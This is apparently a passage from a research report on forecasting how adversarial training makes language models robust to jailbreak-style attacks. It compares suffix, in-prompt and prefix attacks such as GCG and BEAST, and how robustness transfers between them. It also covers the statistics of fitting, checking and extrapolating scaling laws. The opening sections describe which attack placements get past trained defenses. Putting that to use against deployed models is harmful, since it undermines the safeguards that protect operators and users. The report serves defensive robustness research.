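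As models of every size became more robust to GCG, they became roughly proportionally more robust to BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. Training against random suffixes, by contrast, lowered GCG's success rate only from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and by less on large ones. The researchers suspect that small models start out with such crude weaknesses that just seeing strange suffixes helps them, while large models need harder examples to improve further.

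They also ran GCG with its tokens in places other than the end of the prompt, which changes the threat model.

| Attack used for testing | Transfer after training against GCG suffixes |
|---|---|
| BEAST suffix | Strong at all sizes |
| GCG tokens inserted 90% of the way through the prompt | Most of the robustness carries over in large models; small ones improve more slowly or level off |
| GCG tokens at the start of the prompt | Not reliable at any size |

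The results for insertion inside the prompt also vary between tasks. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, transferred its robustness on the spam task, but it did not on the harder task of picking the less harmful conversation. The prefix result is less certain than the others because the researchers ran that attack with only one random seed. The attack takes much more compute, since changing the start of a prompt forces the model to recompute everything after it.

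The exponent therefore depends on both the attack used in training and the attack used in testing. The same checkpoints can give a steep line against suffixes, a shallower one against tokens inside the prompt and a nearly flat one against prefixes. A precise fit for suffixes doesn't help to estimate the other two slopes.

A real attacker can also choose among these attacks. Suppose training has reduced the success rate of suffixes to 2% but left that of prefixes at 60%. An attacker who can use either will succeed on at least 60% of inputs. The success rate of an attacker with several options is at least the highest of the separate rates and at most their sum. If each separate rate follows a power law, both bounds eventually have the slope of the rate that falls most slowly, and so does the attacker's overall rate. The effect is the same as with mixed weaknesses, except that a researcher who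 tests only one attack sees no curvature.

Using several attack algorithms solves only part of this problem. AutoAttack combines four, which makes a model less likely to appear robust just because one attack failed. But all four use the same limit on pixel changes, so they measure robustness under a single threat model.

To forecast robustness to prefix attacks, a researcher would have to run them on every checkpoint and fit a separate curve. A defender could also include prefixes in training, but the existing suffix curve might then no longer apply. Howe and colleagues' training recipe produces a fixed number of attacked examples per round, so every prefix would replace a suffix.

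## How the fit is made and how its error grows

Even for one attack and one training recipe, a researcher must estimate the exponent from a few noisy attack success rates. Several reasonable fitting methods give nearly the same predictions over the measured compute budgets but predictions that differ by large factors beyond them.

### Formula, fitting loss and search

The researcher begins by choosing a formula. A plain power law has two constants, a floor adds a third, and a formula for a rate should also stay below 100%. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a law for prediction loss that stays between a floor and the loss of a model that has learned nothing. With 100% as the upper limit and a single power law inside, their construction becomes

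$$y = E + (1-E)\,\frac{K\,C^{-\alpha}}{1+K\,C^{-\alpha}},$$

which is the log-odds form with a floor.

The fitting loss measures how far a curve misses the points. Least squares on logarithms sums the squared differences between the logarithms of the measured and fitted rates, so a relative miss of 10% counts the same at a rate of 40% as at 1%. Nonlinear least squares on the rates themselves measures misses in percentage points, so the same relative miss counts 1,600 times as much at 40% as at 1%. High rates then dominate the fit, even though a forecast of further improvement depends mostly on the low ones.

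The Huber loss grows with the square of small misses but only linearly with large ones, so one bad run cannot distort the whole curve. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) reports that the most common choice for language-model scaling laws is a Huber loss on logarithms that switches from squared to linear at 0.001, a miss of about 0.1%. That setting suits prediction losses, but with 500 test inputs, counting error alone makes most attack success rates miss by 5% or more. Nearly every point would then lie beyond the switch, and the fit would minimize the sum of absolute misses. If the aim is to protect only against outliers, the switch should be near the size of the counting error.

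Least squares on logarithms gives the constants of a plain power law directly, but adding a floor makes a numerical search necessary. The usual search procedure comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues of how language models' prediction loss depends on model size and data. The procedure starts a local search from each of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes a more stable method for squared errors, in which ordinary least squares (restricted to non-negative values) gives the remaining constants once the exponents are fixed. For a rate with a floor, one can therefore try many values of $\alpha$, solve for $E$ and $A$ at each, and see how quickly the fit worsens away from the best $\alpha$.

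The residuals, which are the gaps between the data points and the fitted line, are worth checking before the exponent. Zhao recommends checking whether they look like noise or follow a pattern, since a pattern may mean that the formula lacks something. If the points at both ends lie above the line and those in the middle lie below it, the curve is flattening. The reverse pattern means that it is steepening, as the log-odds form does at high rates. With three evenly spaced budgets, however, the residuals always form one of these two patterns, so noise around a straight line would look like flattening half the time.

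### From slope error to forecast error

For $m$ budgets spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis over $R$ decades (factors of ten), Canale gives the half-width of the 95% interval for a least-squares slope:

$$\frac{t\,\sigma}{\sqrt{S_{xx}}}, \qquad S_{xx} = (R\ln 10)^2\,\frac{m(m+1)}{12(m-1)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the points around the line in natural logarithms, so $\sigma = 0.1$ means a scatter of about 10%. The multiplier $t$ accounts for estimating $\sigma$ from few points, and is 3.18 for five points and 2.57 for seven.

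| Budgets | Decades covered | Half-width of the exponent's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3.90σ |
| 5 | 1 | 1.75σ |
| 5 | 2 | 0.87σ |
| 7 | 2 | 0.63σ |
| 20 | 2 | 0.34σ |
| 5 | 4 | 0.44σ |

Doubling the number of decades the budgets span halves the interval on the exponent. Going from five budgets to 20 over the same range narrows it slightly more. With five budgets over two decades, the scatter must be at most 11% to estimate the exponent to within ±0.1.

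The fitted line pivots around the center of the data, so an error of $\Delta$ in the exponent multiplies or divides the forecast by $10^{\Delta d}$ at a distance of $d$ decades from the center. An error of 0.1 changes the forecast by a factor of 1.6 at two decades and 2.5 at four. If the data cover two decades, those points are one and three decades beyond the largest budget.

A forecast for a new run also has to allow for error in the line's height and for the scatter of the new run itself. With $x$ for $\ln C$, $\bar{x}$ for its average over the data and $x^*$ for its value at the new budget, the half-width of the 95% interval for $\ln y$ is

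$$t\,\sigma\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}+\frac{(x^*-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}}.$$

Suppose a researcher measures the rate at five budgets from 1 to 100, with 10% scatter, and gets the familiar line, on which the rate falls from 40% at a budget of 1 to 20% at 10 and 10% at 100.

| Budget | Forecast | 95% interval for a new run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 6.7% to 15% |
| $10^3$ | 5% | 2.9% to 8.5% |
| $10^4$ | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.0% |
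| $10^6$ | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.8% |

The uncertainty is far larger when the fit is used to estimate the compute needed to reach a given rate. The exponent's interval runs from −0.39 to −0.21. If the line pivots at the center of the data, exponents in that interval give budgets from 22,000 to 12 million for a rate of 1%, with a best estimate of 210,000.

These intervals assume the formula is correct. Zhao and Ren note that when the formula includes a floor, the error in the floor is correlated with the errors in the height and exponent. Researchers therefore often use a bootstrap, which refits the curve to many altered copies of the data. For their loss curves, Barkeshli and colleagues keep each budget fixed, flip the signs of the residuals at random, refit the floor, height and exponent together, and repeat this 4,000 times. The spread of the results gives an interval for each constant.

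Bryant and Liu warn that the spread of the refitted curves is too narrow for a forecast, because it leaves out both the scatter of a new run and any systematic error from a wrong formula. They suggest conformal prediction, which builds the interval from actual forecasting errors. They sort the runs along the axis to be extrapolated, fit the lowest 40%, predict the others and record the errors. They repeat this, raising the cut by 5% at a time until it passes 85%, and use the quantiles of all the errors as the interval. This method needs more data than most robustness studies have, since a 90% interval with 5% in each tail requires at least 19 recorded errors. The interval also has the same relative width at every new compute budget, so errors collected over short distances will probably understate the error of a distant forecast.

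### Small counts and zeros

An attack that succeeds on ten of 500 inputs has a measured success rate of 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. If the power law's exponent is −0.3, reducing the rate from 3.6% to 1.1% would take more than 50 times the compute. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations. The textbook alternative adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the textbook interval contained the true value less than 95% of the time across the rates tested, while the Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%.

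The textbook interval has zero width when no attack succeeds, so the 0.6% limit given earlier for 500 trials is instead the true success rate $p$ at which the chance of no successes, $(1-p)^{500}$, is 5%.

Low rates are noisier on a log scale. For a rate $y$ measured over $n$ trials, the standard error of $\ln y$ is about $\sqrt{(1-y)/(ny)}$. With 500 trials, that is 5% at a rate of 40%, 13% at 10%, 31% at 2% and 45% at 1%. Unweighted least squares on the logarithms treats these points as equally reliable.

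Zero has no logarithm, and the usual workarounds can change the fitted exponent substantially. Suppose the true rate is $0.2\,C^{-0.6}$, and tests on 500 inputs at budgets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 find 100, 25, 6 and 0 successes. The zero is unsurprising, since the law predicts an average of 1.6 successes at that budget and a count of zero about one time in five.

| Treatment of the zero | Fitted exponent |
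|---|---|
| Leave the point out | −0.61 |
| Replace 0 with half a success | −0.75 |
| Replace 0 with a twentieth of a success | −1.05 |
| Fit the counts with a binomial model | −0.64 |

The replacement value is arbitrary, and in this example it determines the answer. Leaving the point out happens to work well here but is biased over many repetitions. A researcher who keeps the point at a budget of 1,000 only when at least one attack succeeds will find an average rate of 0.40%, when the true rate is 0.32%. Points are dropped most often where the rate is low, so the curve appears to flatten and can look like it has a floor.

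The binomial model avoids the logarithm of the measured rate. If $k_i$ of $n_i$ attacks succeed at budget $C_i$, and the formula gives a rate of $y_i$, the researcher chooses the constants that maximize

$$\sum_i \left[k_i\ln y_i + (n_i-k_i)\ln(1-y_i)\right].$$

A zero count contributes $n_i\ln(1-y_i)$, which favors low rates without forcing the fitted rate to zero. Canale recommends this model for counts of successful attacks, or a beta-binomial version that allows extra scatter between runs. In the example, the binomial model's 95% interval is about −0.77 to −0.52, which covers only counting error.

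### Keeping the result for each prompt

An average success rate discards information about which inputs are hard to attack. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to estimate an exponent for repeated attempts. Its data include attacks on 159 harmful requests, with many independent tries at each. If one try succeeds on a given request with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ tries fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. Yet the negative logarithm of the success rate averaged over requests often falls as a power law, $k^{-b}$.

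Requests that almost never yield explain the difference. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all tries fail is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is close to a power law with exponent −1. In general, the exponent is $-b$ when the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, gave in to every request within the allowed number of tries, so it had no such group of stubborn requests, and its curve fell faster than a power law.

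The standard estimator calculates the average success rate at several values of $k$ and fits a line on log-log axes. The researchers instead fitted a probability distribution to the single-try success rates and derived the exponent from its shape near zero. Requests with no observed success stay in the data as a group whose single-try success rate $p$ lies between zero and one divided by the number of tries. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the standard one's relative error, or needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy. The true exponent of the real data is unknown, so the only evidence for the method there is that it roughly agrees with the standard one when there are many samples.

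This exponent describes repeated attacks on a fixed model, so it cannot replace an exponent for defense compute. But a study of adversarial training could record the outcome for every input at every checkpoint, which would show whether the remaining successful attacks come from a small group of inputs that training hardly affects.

### Runs that never reach the target

When the outcome is the compute needed to reach a target rate, some runs end before reaching it. Statisticians call these results censored, because they give only a lower limit on the compute needed. Dropping these runs makes the requirement look too small, because the runs that remain are those that needed less compute. Treating the compute a run had used when it ended as the amount it needed has the same effect.

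Canale used a model that needs only limits. In the study of required compute and model size, a run's required compute $B$ lies between the last tested checkpoint above the target, at budget $l$, and the first one that meets it, at budget $u$. The model assumes that $\ln B$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu = a + \alpha\ln N$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the run contributes the probability

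$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln u-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln l-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

and a run that never reaches the target contributes the same expression with the first term equal to 1. The usual large-sample intervals were too narrow for this design. In simulations they contained the true exponent only 90% to 92% of the time, so Canale widened them using the $t$ distribution, which raised that to between 93% and 96%.

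The model also assumes that every run would eventually reach the target. If some runs have a floor above the target, no amount of compute is enough, but the fit will still return a finite requirement for them as long as other runs succeeded.

### Checkpoints, seeds and tuning

Checkpoints from one training run share a random seed and everything that happened in earlier rounds, so a model that is unusually robust after round 5 will probably still be unusually robust after round 10. The ordinary formula for slope error assumes independent noise at each point, as *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) points out, so it gives too narrow an interval for these checkpoints. For 50 checkpoints from one run, spread over two decades with 10% scatter, the formula gives a half-width of only 0.02. But if the slope varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.1, another run's slope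 could easily differ by 0.2, however many checkpoints the researcher saves from the first.

Checkpoints are still useful for seeing the shape of a curve. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which using checkpoints made fits to prediction loss substantially more accurate, though *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found the benefit unreliable. The researcher should resample whole runs to estimate the interval. *Error attribution in gradient random walk methods for parabolic equations* (2026), a paper on numerical simulation, does this for log-log slopes. It draws from 20 to 30 seeds at random with replacement, uses the same draw at every setting, and refits 5,000 times. With two seeds there are only three possible samples: the first seed twice, the second twice, or one of each.

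Differences between seeds can exceed the effect under study. In Canale's spam data, the compute a run needed typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of 1.8 in either direction. An exponent of 0.60 implies a factor of only about 1.65 between neighboring model sizes, so the trend is visible only across many sizes. Bryant and Liu also found large differences between repeats in a public collection of language-model runs. Of the 18 settings with repeats, most agreed closely, but at three the repeats differed by 0.17 to 0.36 in prediction loss, as much as the typical error of the best forecasts on that collection.

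For classifiers without adversarial training, Howe and colleagues plot the median of at least three seeds and shade the range from the lowest result to the highest. With three seeds, a fourth run has only a 50% chance of falling within this range, though the shading is easily mistaken for a 95% interval.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends using a limited budget to train models of more sizes, each with its own seed, rather than to repeat one size. The extra sizes help reveal curvature, but a few repeats are still needed to distinguish a poor fit from ordinary variation between runs.

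Averaging over more seeds does not remove the error caused by poor tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small language models are much more sensitive to training settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four or 16 settings per size produced no usable scaling law, and the fit was accurate only with 256. If adversarial training behaves the same way, light tuning will hurt the smallest runs most, and the fitted line will be too steep.

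### Errors on the compute axis

Regression normally treats values on the horizontal axis as exact, but compute is an estimate. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested how much such errors matter. The parameter counts listed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same models. Refitting the law with three versions of the counts did not meaningfully change its constants or the recommended 20 training tokens per parameter.

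The researchers then distorted the counts on purpose.

| Distortion of the parameter counts | Effect on the size of the exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Multiply all by one constant | Almost none, because the height adjusts |
| Add a constant between −40 and +40 million | Rises from 0.20 to 0.48 |
| Stretch their logarithms by a factor $s$ | Divides it by $s$ |
| Add random noise | Lowers it slightly and widens its error |

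The additive distortion is large because the smallest model has only 42 million parameters. A researcher can make the same mistake with defense compute $C$ by adding the compute $c$ of the initial fine-tuning to every checkpoint. If the rate follows $C^{-\alpha}$, the local slope on the plotted axis becomes $-\alpha\,(1+c/C)$. When $c$ equals the smallest defense budget, the curve is twice as steep as it should be at that budget, but only 1% too steep at 100 times that budget.

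Stretching occurs when the size of the unit changes along the curve. For the smallest Pythia model, the earlier example, a fall from 20% to 5% between rounds 5 and 60, has an exponent of −0.37 in compute but −0.56 in rounds, because later rounds take more compute. Both are correct, but a defender who applies the exponent for rounds to a compute budget will greatly overestimate the gain in robustness.

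### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

Even when compute is known exactly and the formula is correct, the data may not determine the constants. In the earlier example of a curve with a 5% floor, fits with floors of 0%, 5% and 8% all come within 0.7 percentage points of the three measured rates. At a budget of $10^8$, they predict rates of 0.6%, 5.2% and 8.1%.

Mlodozeniec and Frei show that this is common in scaling-law fits. On synthetic data, they found two fits within 1% of the lowest possible fitting loss that, when extended to 300 times the measured range, differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same prediction loss. In four published collections of language-model runs, fits at least as good as the one a standard search returned differed by factors of 14 to 146 in required compute. The standard search's fitting loss was 2% to 180% above the minimum.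 An earlier reanalysis traced Chinchilla's implausibly narrow confidence intervals to a related fault, a search that stopped too soon during the bootstrap.

They propose reporting the range of forecasts from all near-optimal fits. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculates a lower limit on the fitting loss in each, and discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal fit. It then splits the remaining boxes until it has reliable limits on the forecast. For a law with three constants, such as a power law with a floor, computing each end of the range took less than a minute in their synthetic example.

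The range treats each measured loss as exact, so it can't replace a confidence interval. When attack success rates have counting errors of 10% or 30%, the true curve could easily lie well outside the 1% tolerance, so the real uncertainty would be wider than the range.

More runs of the same kind may not help. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied language models whose training data grow in fixed proportion to their size. The benefits of size and data then rise together, and if their exponents are similar, the fit can estimate the combined effect but can barely separate the two. Many pairs of constants match every run but give different predictions when the proportion changes. Adversarial training runs have the same problem when the number of rounds and the strength of the training attack rise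 together.

### Why a high R² says little

Papers often support a power law by reporting $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\ln y$ that the fitted line accounts for. A fit with a high $R^2$ can still extrapolate badly, as two of the earlier examples show. The plain power law fitted to the curve with a 5% floor has an $R^2$ of 0.999, but its forecast at $10^8$ is nine times too low. The one fitted to the mixture of a fast and a slow weakness has an $R^2$ of 0.996, and its forecast at $10^6$ is 16 times too low. Any curve that falls steadily over a short range is close to a straight line there, and $R^2$ measures the fit only within that range.

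*Power-law distributions in empirical data* warns that a high $R^2$ is not evidence of a power law. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* gives the example of links between blogs, where a straight line had an $R^2$ of 0.898 even though the data were visibly curved and a different distribution fitted far better.

A low $R^2$ can also be misleading, because $R^2$ depends on the steepness of the trend as well as the scatter. With five compute budgets spanning a factor of 100 and 10% scatter, an exponent of −0.5 gives an $R^2$ of about 0.99, while an exponent of −0.05 gives roughly 0.6, even though the exponent is estimated equally precisely in both cases. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) likewise attributes its lowest $R^2$ values to nearly flat, noisy curves rather than to problems with the fits.

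When a paper omits the confidence interval, $R^2$ can help to reconstruct it. For a straight-line fit to $m$ independent points, the half-width of the interval as a share of the exponent is

$$t\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{(m-2)\,R^2}}.$$

The image-classifier study by Debenedetti and colleagues fits 19 points with an $R^2$ of 0.76. If that $R^2$ was computed on the logarithms, the exponent of 0.01 has an uncertainty of ±29%, or an interval of about 0.007 to 0.013. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since each point is the best of several runs and the published exponent is rounded. Even with this interval, the compute needed to go from 60% to 71% robust accuracy would range from about 500,000 to 20 billion times the original.

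## How extrapolations have fared when larger runs were made

A close fit is weak evidence about larger budgets. A held-out scale test is a better check, in which researchers fit a law to the smaller runs only and compare its predictions with larger runs. They have done this many times for the prediction loss of neural networks and less often for task scores. No published study appears to have forecast attack success against language models at a larger adversarial-training budget and then trained the models to check.

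### Loss at up to a hundred times the compute

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted a law for prediction loss to language models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to choose between methods and kept models with 268 million for the final test. The separate test size matters because choosing the method that best predicts the held-out runs is in effect fitting to them.

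The law had the usual form, the sum of a floor, a term for model size and a term for data. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the largest test run used about 64 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The researchers tried between 826 and 934 training settings at each of the four small sizes, 128 at each middle size and 64 at the largest. The law described the best result for each combination of size and data.

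Loss here is in bits per character, the average number of bits the model uses to encode one character of text. The typical error was about 0.003 bits at 67 million parameters, 0.005 at 134 million and 0.0045 at 268 million. For comparison, fewer than a third of the settings tried at 134 million came within 0.1 bits of the best loss.

Thorough tuning mattered most, but two refinements also made the forecast more precise. Letting the learning rate decay before measuring the loss cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, and tuning separately for each combination of size and data cut it by half. Robustness curves often use checkpoints from the middle of training, when the learning rate may still be high. Such a checkpoint can be worse than a run planned to end at the same budget, so a curve through checkpoints may predict finished models poorly.

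In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) studied models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, forecast the results of larger runs, and only then trained five larger models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest fitted runs. The predictions missed by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. The fit could not determine the floor, which might have been anywhere from 0 to about 0.2, but this uncertainty had little effect on predictions over this range of extrapolation.

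The percentage errors make the forecast look better than it was. Loss fell only from 0.7859 to 0.7583 across the five models, so a guess of 0.77 for all of them would have been within about 2%. The law predicted a fall of 0.0240 rather than the actual 0.0276, understating the improvement by 13%. A defender deciding whether to pay for a larger run needs to know the improvement, and a small percentage error in the total loss can hide a much larger percentage error in the improvement.

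The choice of formula can matter more than the distance. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted two laws to language models trained with up to $10^{21}$ FLOPs and tested both on three models trained with about ten times as much. The standard law adds the terms for size and data. The new one raises their sum to a fitted power $k$, so that the benefit of more data depends on model size:

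$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}.$$

On held-out runs within the fitted range, the average errors were 0.81% for the standard law and 0.33% for the new one, with $R^2$ values of 0.992 and 0.998. On the three large models, the errors were 5.17% and 0.70%. When the researchers fitted only a subset of runs that used about a fifth of the total compute, the errors on the large models rose to 14.63% and 1.15%. The new law's extra constant made little difference at the largest scale in a second collection of runs, where the error was 2.46% without it and 2.31% with it.

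Errors were also large in two other tests. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, predicted held-out Pythia losses with an average error of 5.89%, or 10.22% for the versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used to fit the law.

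| Test | Quantity predicted | Distance beyond the fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Language-model loss | 8 times the size, 64 times the compute | About 0.0045 bits per character |
| Uslu and colleagues | Jet-classification loss | Up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average |
| Videau and colleagues, standard law | Language-model loss | About 10 times the compute | 5.17% |
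| Videau and colleagues, new law | Language-model loss | About 10 times the compute | 0.70% |
| Zhao and Ren | Language-model loss | Held-out results from Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters | 5.89% |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | Language-model loss | Up to 20 times the size | About 8% |

These results support extrapolating a well-measured loss to 10 to 100 times the compute. But the errors differ too much between formulas fitted to the same runs to give a general rule for how accurate an extrapolation will be.

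### Further out, the forecast is mostly the floor

Lourie and colleagues also tested how much a law depends on which runs are sampled. They estimated it several times from independent samples, each with 128 runs at the four small sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged further out because the estimated floors varied greatly between samples.

This happens because the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows, until the forecast consists almost entirely of the floor. The same happens with attack success rates. On the earlier curve with a 5% floor, the floor makes up 31% of the rate at the largest measured budget of 100 and 78% at a budget of $10^5$. An error in the floor that hardly affects the fit therefore becomes most of the error in a distant forecast.

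Lourie and colleagues conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve starts to level off. A defender therefore can't get a trustworthy estimate until much of the available improvement has already happened.

### Task scores have been harder to predict

A language model's loss matters mainly because it is supposed to predict task performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores relate to pretraining loss. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and stayed close to the expected curve. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were too noisy to use, had no trend, or stayed flat before jumping. A late jump is especially hard to forecast because the small models may show no sign of it.

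The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. On CoQA, a question-answering task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets appeared better.

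The 39% figure measures how often a curve fit the data, not how often a forecast succeeded. The reinforcement-learning run by Khatri and colleagues is closer to a failed forecast, because it leveled off far below its fitted ceiling.

### Attack success is a thresholded rate

Attack success rate resembles a task score more than a loss. Each attack either succeeds or fails, and a narrow success counts as much as a clear one. Zhao notes that a loss can change smoothly while a thresholded measure changes abruptly, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* likewise attributes the apparently sudden appearance of some abilities to nonlinear scoring.

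A two-class spam filter that chooses the more probable class misclassifies an attacked email when it gives the correct class a probability below 50%, which corresponds to a loss above $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If attacks succeed on 20% of emails with a loss of 5 on each, and training lowers those losses to 2, the average loss over all emails falls by 0.6, but all of those attacks still succeed. If the filter instead starts by giving the correct class a probability of 49% on those emails and training raises it to 51%, the attack success rate falls from 20% to zero, while the average loss falls by only 0.008.

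The shape of the curve depends on how the inputs are spread around the threshold. Define an input's margin as the log-odds that the model gives the correct class under attack, so that the attack succeeds when the margin is negative. Suppose the average margin grows steadily with the logarithm of defense compute, as $m = a + b\ln C$. If the individual margins follow a logistic distribution with scale $s$ around that average, then

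$$\frac{y}{1-y} = e^{-m/s} = e^{-a/s}\,C^{-b/s},$$

which is the log-odds form with exponent $-b/s$. If the margins instead follow a normal distribution, and the average rises by one standard deviation for every tenfold increase in compute, the rate can go from 84% to 50%, 16%, 2.3% and 0.13%. The first tenfold increase divides it by 1.7 and the last by 17, so a power law fitted to the early points would be far too pessimistic. And if training cannot move the margins of 3% of the inputs, the rate levels off near 3% in either case.

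Most inputs can show the same steady progress under any of these curves. At low attack success rates, the forecast depends on the few inputs with the lowest margins, and an average over all inputs contains little information about them.

Attack success is also likely to be more predictable than the average task score, because adversarial training directly lowers the loss on attacked inputs, whereas pretraining improves task scores only as a by-product. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, the loss also tracked robust accuracy closely, at least for models trained on the best dataset. The 39% figure from ordinary tasks therefore probably understates how predictable attack success is, while the accurate loss forecasts overstate it.

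A researcher can reduce the problem by recording the loss or margin for every attacked input, as well as whether the attack succeeded. Another continuous measure is the compute an attack needs to succeed. *Risk Under Pressure* found that the larger Qwen2.5 models took 20 times as much compute to break with GCG as the smaller ones, though attack success rates were similar. A forecast based on success rate alone would have missed that difference.

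### A held-out test for adversarial training

The closest published test for language models is Canale's prediction for the largest Pythia model in the spam experiments, but it held out a model size rather than the largest training budgets. For images, a law was tested on the record CIFAR-10 model, at nearly six times the fitted compute. A study of language models could begin with the checkpoints of Howe and colleagues. For the smallest Pythia model, a researcher could fit the rates up to round 20 and predict the rate at round 60, where defense compute is about six times higher. The large models were trained for only five rounds, which gives too few points to do the same.

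New, separate runs would give a better test than checkpoints from one run, which share a history and follow an attack schedule that depends on the run's planned length. A researcher could train models to planned budgets of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 units and reserve runs at 1,000 and 10,000 for checking. The researcher would have to fix the rule for strengthening the attack, the formulas and the scoring method in advance.

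The rival formulas should include a power law and the log-odds form, each with and without a floor. A fifth forecast should repeat the last measured rate, because a law that cannot beat this guess is useless for planning. The researcher can then score each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of successful attacks, allowing for variation between runs. Scoring by differences in percentage points would again give too little weight to low rates.

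Even a larger run may not distinguish between rival formulas. In the running example, the power law predicts a rate of 5% at a budget of 1,000, while the curve with a 4% floor predicts 7.2%. With five fitted budgets and 10% scatter, the power law's 95% interval runs from 2.9% to 8.5%, so a measured rate of 7.2% would not rule out the power law. Testing the large run on more inputs would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the fit. At a budget of 10,000, the floor curve predicts 5.4%, just outside the power law's interval of 1.2% to 5.0%. A convincing test of this floor would therefore need runs at about 100 times the largest fitted budget.

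The fit itself becomes more precise if the researcher measures the right budgets more carefully. Lourie and colleagues point out that a straight-line forecast is a weighted sum of the measured values, here the logarithms of the rates:

$$\widehat{\ln y}(x^*) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j \ln y_j, \qquad h_j = \frac{1}{m} + \frac{(x^*-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{S_{xx}}.$$

With five budgets evenly spaced on a log scale from 1 to 100 and a forecast for 1,000, the weights of the fitted points in the forecast are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, from the smallest budget to the largest. A small relative error at the largest fitted budget therefore changes the forecast by about the same percentage, while the same error at the middle budget has a fifth of the effect. The largest budget also usually has the fewest successful attacks, which makes its measured attack success rate the noisiest. It should get the most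 test inputs and repeated runs.

The held-out budgets need repeated runs too. In another experiment, Canale measured how many training examples it takes to stop Qwen2.5 models from agreeing with a user's stated opinion. The only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples than predicted from the smaller models. Canale then added two runs with new random seeds, and both results fell within the predicted interval. With only the first run, an unlucky seed would have made the law appear to fail.

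Finally, the researcher should attack all the models again with methods not used in training, such as GCG with new seeds and more iterations, then a different algorithm, preferably one published after training ended. For each new attack, the researcher should fit a separate law to results at the small budgets and test it at the large ones. A law for random suffixes could pass every held-out test with that attack while GCG still succeeded on more than 10% of inputs, as it did against all the models that Howe and colleagues trained on random suffixes.

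### How exact a forecast has to be

A defender could reply that a budget decision needs much less than this. If the forecast is only used to choose which of several options to scale up, it has to rank them correctly, and errors common to all of them cancel out. Zhao and Ren, for example, used language models with 1 million parameters to choose a mixture of training data for models with 1 billion, and the chosen mixture was as good as the best available candidate.

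The predicted ranking of two designs can also depend on whether their fitted laws share a floor. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a language model's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. They fitted laws at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Laws with a shared floor predicted that placing the layers before each block would remain better at every scale, while laws with separate floors predicted that placing them after each block would eventually be better. Both kinds of law predicted the held-out losses about equally well, so the test did not show which forecast was right. The researchers chose placement before each block because it did better near the data and was easier to tune.

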